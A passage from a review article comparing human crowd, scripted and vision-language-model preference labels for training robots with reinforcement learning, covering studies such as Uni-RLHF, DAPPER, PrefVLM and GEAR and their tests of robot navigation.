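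Suppose people think a body stands well with its knees slightly bent, while the formula rewards full height. A robot that learned exactly what people wanted would then score below 1 however many labels it had. The gap of 0.35 on standing may therefore reflect both mistakes and a difference in taste, and the experiment cannot separate the two. This possible difference also makes the early lead of the human labels more convincing, since the results were scored with the program's own formula.

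Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limit in *Uni-RLHF*, a comparison that covers many more tasks. Most of their scores also come from predefined rewards, but they score the driving tests by counting successful runs.

### A hundred crowd workers with written rules

Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 crowd workers aged 18 to 45, none of whom had done research in robotics or reinforcement learning. The workers labelled 2,000 pairs of segments for each task. Segments lasted four seconds in the locomotion and maze tasks and just over three seconds in the driving tasks.

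The instructions went far beyond the one or two sentences that Christiano and colleagues had used. For a walking robot, workers had to rank a normal gait above an unsteady one even if the unsteady robot had travelled further. For driving on a straight road, they worked through an ordered list:

1. Prefer a car that reaches the end of the route to one that doesn't, and a car that stays on the road without colliding to one that leaves it or crashes.
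2. If the average speeds differ by more than 3 metres per second, prefer the faster car.
3. Otherwise, prefer a car that keeps to the target lane.
4. Call a tie if the cars hardly differ in speed or in time spent in that lane.

This is close to what SPLC's program does, except that people do it. The workers also saw five examples with the researchers' reasoning. They judged some pairs that experts had already labelled, and the researchers threw out labels that fell below an accuracy threshold.

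To test the procedure, the team had experts label 300 segments of a car turning left at a junction. Crowd workers then labelled segments with the task description alone, with the description and examples, and with the description, examples and filter. Accuracy improved with each addition, and the final labels matched the experts' 98 percent of the time.

The filter produces some of that match by removing labels that contradict the experts. Rules about collisions and finishing lines also leave little room for taste. The 98 percent figure shows that untrained people can apply a stated standard accurately, at least on this task, but not how far they would agree on which car they would rather ride in.

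### The same algorithms as SPLC, a different result

Yuan and colleagues used the three offline algorithms that Chen and colleagues later used in SPLC. They fitted two kinds of reward model to each set of labels: a simple network that scores one step at a time and a preference transformer like SPLC's. The table gives average scores, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. In the maze tasks, a four-legged robot must reach a goal, so the score is in effect the percentage of runs that reach it.

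| Tasks | Algorithm | Simple, scripted | Simple, crowd | Transformer, scripted | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Locomotion | IQL | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Locomotion | CQL | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| Locomotion | TD3+BC | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Mazes | IQL | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Mazes | CQL | 29.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| Mazes | TD3+BC | 28.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 |

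With the transformer, crowd labels scored at most 1.6 points below scripted labels, and they scored higher under CQL and TD3+BC on both kinds of task. In SPLC, human labels scored below scripted labels by 12.8 points under CQL and 28.4 under TD3+BC. Real annotators therefore do not always produce the pattern that Chen and colleagues attributed to subjectivity, even with the same algorithms and a similar reward model.

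Crowd labels fell far behind scripted labels only in locomotion under TD3+BC, where they trailed by 23 points with the simple network but led by 8 with the transformer. Both networks used the same crowd labels, so the deficit depended on the network and not just on the annotators' judgements. SPLC's human-labelled reward also did worst under TD3+BC.

Each figure averages only three training runs per dataset, and scores sometimes varied widely between runs. One of the walking scores averaged into the 51.9 was 74.5, with a standard deviation of 59.1. The maze averages for TD3+BC depend almost entirely on two datasets from the smallest maze, because the algorithm scored close to zero on the four datasets from larger mazes even with the true reward.

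The scripted labeller may also have been at a disadvantage in the mazes, where the true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A program that only adds up this reward has to call a tie whenever neither robot reaches the goal, while the crowd workers were told to compare how far each robot still had to go.

Later work on the locomotion tasks suggests that the reward model can matter more than the source of the labels. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced a diffusion-based reward model. With only scripted labels and what appears to be CQL, it raised the locomotion average from about 55 to 78, level with the true reward, and raised the score on one set of hopping recordings from 2 to 95. By comparison, switching from scripted to crowd labels had moved the CQL locomotion averages in the table by less than 4 points.

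### Driving, games and a test of human likeness

The driving tests resemble crowd navigation more closely than the mazes do, because the car has to deal with other traffic. Yuan and colleagues trained the policies with IQL and counted successful runs.

| Task | Handcrafted reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cruising on a three-lane road | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Turning left at a junction | 53% | 52% | 70% |
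| Coping with cars that cut in | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 63% | 71% |

Policies trained on crowd labels scored 8 points higher on average than those trained on scripted labels, with most of the gain coming from the left turn. In one example, the car trained on the handcrafted reward ran into a vehicle that was waiting to cross, while the car trained on crowd labels stopped behind it and then went through. The researchers describe the crowd-trained policy as more conservative. That caution helped here, but in SPLC the cautious robot often ran out of time.

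The driving comparison is itself biased in favour of people, because their first instruction was to prefer the car that arrives without crashing, which is nearly the definition of success. The scripted labeller used a formula with eight terms, including penalties for changing lanes and for each time step. In both SPLC and the driving tests, the best results came from the labeller whose criteria were closest to the test, which was the program in SPLC and the crowd in driving. The labelling criteria may well matter more than whether the labeller is a person.

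Human labels can also train better policies than scripted labels, even when judged by the reward used to write the script. Yuan and colleagues trained policies for five Atari video games and asked crowd workers to play each game for at least ten minutes before labelling. They used the game's points both to score the policies and to generate the scripted labels. Crowd labels led to higher scores in all five games, although three of the margins were tiny. The largest margin was in *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, with a score of 33.5 for crowd labels and 3.0 for scripted ones. The clips lasted only two seconds, so the ball may often have hit no bricks, but a person could still see whether the paddle was about to miss it.

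Some qualities can't be captured by a formula, so the researchers asked people to judge the finished behaviour. Workers had compared clips of a walking body on several attributes, including how human it looked, and the team trained a policy that could be set to different levels of each. Five evaluators then watched three clips without knowing the settings. All five identified the clip set to look most human, and four identified the one set to look least human. The test is very small, but it measures whether people see the intended differences, which a predefined reward cannot do here.

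### When ten labels have to do the work

A more recent comparison used far fewer human labels. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) start from ten labelled pairs. Their program finds unlabelled clips that look similar and gives them matching labels, which produces thousands of extra pairs. The average score over seven datasets was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones.

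Most of that small gap comes from one dataset, a mixture of mediocre and expert walking, where the score was 108.1 with scripted labels and 90.8 with human labels. On five of the other datasets, the two scores were within 4 points of each other. The human labels for the locomotion tasks came from the *Preference Transformer* dataset, and four people without a robotics background labelled the robot-arm tasks.

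Luu and colleagues also ran the control that Li, Misra and colleagues recommend, training policies on deliberately wrong rewards. On the same walking dataset, policies trained with a reward of zero at every step scored 100.7. The human-labelled reward may therefore have been worse than no reward, although scores varied enough between training runs that the difference could be due to chance. On a similar hopping dataset, policies scored 53.6 with zero reward and 109.3 with human labels, so the labels clearly helped there.

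With only ten labelled pairs, one unusual answer is a tenth of the evidence, and the program can copy it onto many other clips. The walking result could come from one or two such answers, and we can infer little from it about a reward learned from 2,000 pairs.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether choosing which pairs annotators see improves results, collecting 100 new crowd labels for each selection method. Compared with picking pairs at random, picking those on which several reward models disagreed raised the score from 47.0 to 64.4 in a maze and from 42.8 to 63.3 on hopping.

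Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, got a less encouraging result from the existing *Uni-RLHF* labels. They tested five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and used the estimates to choose which questions to ask. Averaged over 12 tasks, none of the five methods improved learning of the crowd's preferences compared with choosing questions at random. With scripted labels, three of them had clearly improved learning.

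Their method picks the pair with the highest expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{label}) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(\text{label} \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits and θ is one of the reward models that fit the labels so far. Suppose two equally likely models remain, and one gives segment A a 95 percent chance of being preferred while the other gives it 5 percent. The average is 50 percent, so the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Knowing which model was right would reduce it to 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits. If both models give segment A a 50 percent chance, the gain is 0 and the method skips the pair.

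The calculation assumes that all the answers reflect a single reward. If one worker wants speed and the next wants a steady gait, the answer to a carefully chosen question may mainly reflect which worker answered it. Zhou and Biyik suspect that such differences explain the result, and note that their method is meant for a single annotator.

They did not test that explanation, and a smaller pool of pairs could also explain the result. In the scripted experiments the program could choose from 150,000 pairs, while *Uni-RLHF* has only 2,000 labelled pairs per task, which leaves fewer useful pairs to find. Retraining on one worker's labels at a time would help show which explanation is right, if each worker labelled enough pairs.

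The two studies also measured different things. Yuan and colleagues scored the robot's performance, while Zhou and Biyik scored how well the reward model predicted crowd labels it had not seen. Better label prediction need not mean better robot performance. In Zhou and Biyik's scripted experiments, reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted labels trained policies that performed about equally well.

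## Trials of ways to reduce the effect

Researchers have tried to improve robots trained on imperfect labels by changing the questions annotators answer, replacing the annotators, or using the labels for something other than a reward. These trials also help to identify the cause of poor results. If a robot improves when annotators get better questions, the old labels were probably part of the problem. There is less reason to blame the annotators if the robot improves just as much with the same labels and a different method of fitting a model to them.

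### Asking annotators for their reasons

A preference label records that an annotator chose segment A, but not whether she liked its clearance, speed or smoothness. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to collect and use annotators' reasons. In the trial, a simulated off-road robot has to reach a goal without hitting fixed obstacles, with no pedestrians present.

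1. An annotator watches two clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, and picks the better one.
2. She ticks one or more reasons from a list, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness.
3. A network with two outputs learns from 350 such answers, a tenth of them held back for checking. One output scores each step, and the other predicts which reasons the annotator ticked.
4. The policy trains on an ordinary task reward plus the learned score, multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or 0.2.

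The network minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{reason}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the choices, and the second is a similar loss on the reasons. If the annotator ticked "safe clearance" but not "shorter path", and the network gave them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, the second term is −ln 0.7 − ln 0.6, or about 0.87.

The third term, regularisation, is the average squared score in each clip plus the average squared change between steps. It does not depend on the annotators' answers. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 1 + 0 = 1, while scores of 0, 0, 0 and 4, which have the same sum, give 4 + 5.3 = 9.3. The term therefore favours rewards spread evenly over a clip.

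| Weight of learned reward | Trained on | Success rate | Chosen in blind comparison |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% |
| 0.1 | Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% |
| 0.1 | Choices, regularised | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | Choices and reasons, regularised | 78.3% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| 0.2 | Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| 0.2 | Choices, regularised | 81.7% | 81.8% |
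| 0.2 | Choices and reasons, regularised | 73.3% | 80.0% |

A robot trained on the task reward alone succeeded in 67.5 percent of runs, so a reward learned only from choices did not help. Adding reasons raised success by 7 points at the first weight and 3 points at the second. Regularisation without reasons raised it by 8 and 17 points. Combining the two gave a success rate 3 points higher than regularisation alone at the first weight and 8 points lower at the second.

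These differences are uncertain. The published standard deviations are consistent with two sets of 30 runs per variant. If that is how many runs there were, the 17-point gain has a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 32 points, and every other gain over choices alone has an interval that includes zero.

In the blind comparison, three annotators judged matched pairs of runs without knowing which policy had produced which, and they could skip a pair. The last column shows how often they chose the variant's run, apparently over one by the robot trained on the task reward alone. If so, the annotators preferred the robot with no learned reward to the one whose learned reward came from choices alone. Adding either reasons or regularisation reversed that result, and adding both brought no further improvement.

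The simpler remedy, fitting the reward with a penalty, worked at least as well as asking annotators for reasons, even though it left the annotators and their answers unchanged. This suggests that the main weakness was a poorly fitted reward, which is plausible with only about 315 training labels. Chen and colleagues could easily run a similar test on SPLC by refitting their human-labelled reward with the same penalty and checking whether timeouts under TD3+BC become rarer.

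The reasons annotators tick could still be useful for studying subjectivity. If two annotators disagree and one ticks clearance while the other ticks a shorter path, they probably want different things. If they disagree but both tick clearance, one of them may have misjudged a distance. The study did not compare reasons like this. A fixed list of reasons can also bias annotators, because someone who sees "shorter path" on every screen may start to care more about length.

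### Training people to fit the model

A Bradley-Terry fit goes wrong if annotators compare something other than what the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring annotators' comparisons in line with that assumption by showing them the quantity they were meant to compare, teaching them to work it out, or rewording the question. The quantity was either partial return, the reward collected within a segment, or regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour.

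In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Each number moved people's answers towards the preference model based on it, although nobody had told them to use it. But researchers can show these numbers only if they already know the reward, so the method can't be used when the reward still has to be learned.

Training annotators is more practical. In one study, groups of ten people learned to calculate either regret or partial return in a delivery game, practised with feedback and then labelled 50 pairs of paths. Their labels fitted the intended model better than those of an untrained group. The labels were then divided into sets of various sizes, and a reward was learned from each set. Training in regret made the learned rewards more likely to produce near-optimal routes, but training in partial return made them less likely to, even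 though the labels matched the algorithm's assumption more closely.

The researchers attribute this to limits on what partial-return labels can reveal about a reward. For example, if a robot loses a point every second, a person trained to add up points should rate driving towards the goal and driving away from it as equal, so the label no longer shows which way the robot should go. Making annotators more consistent with a model can therefore remove useful information.

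A further experiment trained people in the delivery game and then had them label paths in a new spaceship game with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over to the new game. Training in regret did not noticeably change people's answers, perhaps because calculating regret tired them, and they reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people already fitted the regret model better than trained people fitted partial return.

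These results show that instructions can change both the labels and the learned reward. The study did not involve robots, and it did not test what happens when annotators want different things, because everyone had learned the same rewards before labelling. For a robot in a lobby, training could do harm if it taught annotators to ignore anything outside the clip, such as a pedestrian the robot is about to reach when the recording stops.

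The opposite approach is to fit the model to the annotators. Tung and colleagues did this for simulated annotators who give too much weight to rare collisions. It is still unclear whether real people's attitudes to risk are stable enough to estimate.

### Choosing pairs that are easier to judge

Some pairs are hard to label because neither clip is clearly better. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, tried to avoid such pairs while teaching a four-legged robot to walk with a chosen body height and tilt. Their method has four steps:

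1. It trains a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model, so that successive policies differ more.
2. It pairs a clip from the newest policy with a clip from an older one.
3. A second network learns from past "can't decide" answers to predict which pairs a labeller can tell apart, and the program shows those pairs more often.
4. The robot earns a bonus for behaviour that is easy to distinguish from earlier attempts.

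To test how hard the judgements were, five people watched a reference video and chose which of two other clips was closer to it in height and tilt. When the clips were about equally close, people could not decide on around 60 percent of pairs. When the difference was large enough, they could always decide. The choices they made were right more than 80 percent of the time at every level of difficulty.

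The main training experiments used a simulated annotator that declined to answer when the difference between two clips was too small. At the strictest setting, a standard method that compared clips from a single policy failed to learn the target posture within 2,000 questions, while DAPPER succeeded.

The reward model may learn little about subtle differences from easier questions, which is probably why Metcalf and colleagues got no reliable benefit from training on the pairs with the most agreement. The bonus, which makes up 60 percent of DAPPER's reward, could also cause problems, because a robot in a lobby could earn it by swerving dramatically. Kadokawa's team limited such behaviour with separate constraints on speed, turning and collisions.

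### Vision-language models in place of people

Replacing annotators with a vision-language model is cheaper and removes disagreement between people. Kadokawa and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5. They gave it three frames from each three-second video and told it to estimate the robot's height and tilt. It was then to compare these estimates between videos using a statistical test, and answer "can't decide" if neither differed significantly. They added the test because such models tend to be overconfident and rarely decline to choose.

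| Measure | Clips from one policy | DAPPER |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pairs without a usable preference | 46.9% | 23.6% |
| Correct labels | 61.9% | 84.7% |
| Smallest error in posture | 0.318 | 0.005 |

An error below 0.02 counted as success, so only DAPPER taught the robot the right posture. GPT-5 had the same instructions in both columns, but its accuracy rose by 23 points because the pairs were different. A labeller's error rate therefore depends partly on the pairs being compared, and this is presumably true of people too.

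Better labels explain only part of the difference in posture. Even when the simulated annotator could tell apart the two items in every pair, the robot with a single policy learned more slowly, because each new policy stayed close to the previous one.

The smaller models that Müller and Kudenko tested also seldom answered "no preference", but a given model used that answer less often on the tasks where its labels were more accurate. Declining to choose is therefore not always a sign of good judgement, since a model that always chooses may be overconfident or may have been given easy pairs.

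*RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models on recordings of real robots. Their accuracy varied widely between types of robot and between scenes. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained specifically to judge robots, was the most accurate overall, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. In both simulated and real-robot tests, more accurate reward models produced better policies.

### Models and people together

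Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, used a model for most labels and saved human effort for the doubtful ones. Their method, PrefVLM, works like this:

1. A vision-language model scores how closely each image in a clip matches a description such as "open the door". The clip with the higher total gets the label.
2. A filter like RIME's compares each label with the reward model's prediction. It keeps labels that fit well and reverses those that fit very badly.
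3. The method sends a random selection of the remaining pairs for human labelling.
4. The human labels train the reward model and also adjust two small layers added to the vision-language model. Those layers also learn to predict which action the robot took between two images, which helps the model keep up as the robot's behaviour changes.

On five simulated robot-arm tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched or beat PEBBLE with 2,000. When Ghosh and colleagues started from a model already adjusted on a related task, 500 human labels were enough. Without human labels, the vision-language model achieved no meaningful success, even when its own labels were filtered. Choosing pairs for human labelling at random worked less well than choosing from the doubtful pairs.

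The combination reduces the number of human labels needed, but it can magnify one person's bias. If an annotator always prefers a wide berth, her answers adjust the vision-language model, which then labels many more pairs the same way. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that human bias can spread to the policy this way. They also send people the pairs that are hardest for the two models, and people may disagree on many of them.

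### One fixed set of criteria

Labelling with a model or a program replaces variation between people with one fixed set of criteria. Suppose four in ten visitors want a robot to pass briskly and six want it to keep its distance. If each visitor compares the two behaviours, keeping its distance wins 60 percent of the time, and a Bradley-Terry fit scores it 0.41 higher. A model told that polite robots keep their distance may choose that behaviour every time. If it does, the labels agree perfectly, and the fitted difference keeps growing until something else limits it. The labels then no longer show that four in ten visitors want a brisk pass.

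The people who write the instructions now choose the criteria, instead of the annotators. In the GPT-5 experiment, the researchers decided that height and tilt mattered and set the threshold for a significant difference. Chen and colleagues made similar choices when they wrote the labelling rule for SPLC. A higher success rate after this change could mean that disagreement among annotators had done harm, or that the new criteria were closer to what the test measured.

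Researchers could separate these explanations by having people apply the same written criteria as the program. Crowd workers in *Uni-RLHF* matched expert labels 98 percent of the time after instruction and filtering. If robots trained on labels from people using the program's criteria did as well as robots trained on the program's labels, the criteria would have been the important change, and replacing the people would be unnecessary.

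### Using comparisons to guide exploration

A different remedy accepts that some labels will be wrong and limits what they can affect. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduced HuGE, a method in which people's comparisons determine where a robot explores but not which behaviour it learns to prefer. Later that year, *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) introduced GEAR, a version of HuGE for robots that practise without a person returning them to the start.

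1. A person sees two situations the robot has been in and clicks on the one closer to the goal, or says that she cannot tell. She can answer at any time, because the robot does not wait for her.
2. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the answers into an estimated distance *d* from each situation to the goal.
3. GEAR discards places that the robot probably cannot reach from where it is. It picks a sub-goal from the rest, with a probability proportional to $e^{-d}$.
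4. The robot heads for the sub-goal and explores. Once it reaches the final goal, it practises the way back.
5. The policy learns from hindsight. Wherever the robot ended up, the program treats that place as the intended goal and trains the policy to imitate the actions that led there.

Suppose a robot chooses between three places with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3, and picks them 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time. If bad labels swap the estimates for the first and last, the robot explores from the best place 9 percent of the time instead of 67. It learns more slowly, but it still goes there, and the policy still learns from what happened on the way. With a reward learned from the same labels, the robot would try to reach the wrong place and might stay there.

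Torne and colleagues added random errors to the distances that a scripted labeller compared. In a simulated building with four rooms, larger errors made the robot take longer to learn, but it still reached the goal. Because the errors were in the distances, they mostly reversed comparisons between similar distances. A labeller who consistently pointed to the wrong room would be a harder test, since a place with a large enough *d* is hardly ever chosen.

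Another of their experiments is directly relevant to the subjectivity claim. They used the PPO algorithm to train robots on a reward learned from scripted comparisons and, separately, on the reward the script had used to make those comparisons. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over four training runs, in each task's own units.

| Method | Four rooms | Maze |
|---|---:|---:|
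| Comparisons guide exploration (HuGE) | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Comparisons train a reward (PPO) | 0.48 | 18.5 |
| The script's own reward (PPO) | 0.05 | 0.0 |

PPO solved both tasks with the original reward but did badly with the reward learned from comparisons. No human annotator was involved, so learning a reward from comparisons can make a robot fail even without annotator subjectivity. PPO failed with both rewards on harder tasks such as stacking blocks, so those results provide little evidence about the labels.

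In a simulated kitchen, 109 volunteers in 13 countries gave 2,678 labels, and the robot did better with these than with labels from a script or with 1,670 labels from four people. The larger group supplied more labels, so the result does not prove that a variety of annotators helps, but there was no sign that it did harm.

### Forty crowd workers and a robot in a living room

The GEAR team then put a small wheeled robot in a real room furnished like a home to learn to travel between opposite corners. It started with about ten recordings of a person driving it. Over the next eight hours, 40 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave 453 labels, or about 11 each. The robot learned to make the trip, and its success rate rose during training. In a second task, a robot arm used 200 labels from 22 workers to learn to push a bowl.

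The real-robot trial by Balsells and colleagues shows that a method of this kind can work with a crowd of workers. It does not show how much harm the method prevented, because they did not also run the robot with deliberately wrong labels, or with a reward learned from the same 453 answers. A camera above the room also helped the robot avoid collisions, so the workers did not have to teach it to do so.

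The team compared different sources of labels only in simulation. In the four-room building, robots learned from 445 labels by 66 crowd workers, 752 by 29 people mostly from computing or robotics, 327 by one non-expert, or 341 by one expert. The researchers saw no loss of performance with non-experts, but they had excluded 12 of the 78 crowd workers after a quality check that included questions with known answers.

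GEAR's annotators judge which of two positions is closer to a corner. People will mostly agree on the answer, so the question, like most of HALO's, leaves little room for taste. GEAR protects success partly by leaving comfort out of what it learns. A robot that cuts off a visitor and one that waits for her both reach the corner, and hindsight training uses both as good examples of how to get there. The robot also has to explore, which Balsells and colleagues warn can be unsafe.

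Later work has developed both sides of this trade-off. In 2026, Müller and Kudenko used labels from a vision-language model as temporary hints for a robot arm, without letting them determine the final goal. The CHOP team went back to labels about how a robot should move. Its annotators judged alternative paths drawn on recorded images, so they didn't have to be in the room with a robot that was still exploring.

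### Which remedies have faced a navigation test

| Remedy | Source of labels | Test of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons or regularisation | Human answers to 350 questions | Success among fixed obstacles, in simulation |
| Training or rewording for annotators | 9 to 43 people per group | Routes in grid games, no robot |
| A model of annotators' attitude to risk | Simulated annotators | Choice of actions near simulated pedestrians |
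| Easier pairs (DAPPER) | Simulated annotators, GPT-5 | Posture of a simulated walking robot |
| Model labels plus human labels (PrefVLM) | A vision-language model and human feedback | Success of a simulated robot arm |
| Rule-generated labels (SPLC) | A program | Success in a simulated crowd |
| Comparisons that guide exploration (GEAR) | 40 crowd workers | Success of a real robot in a furnished room |

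GEAR is the only one of these remedies that has been tested with both real annotators and a real robot doing navigation, but the test included no pedestrians. The study with reasons also measured navigation success with human labels, but in simulation and without pedestrians. SPLC was tested in a crowd but removed the annotators. None of these trials reduced disagreement among a fixed group of annotators and then measured whether a robot got through a crowd more often.
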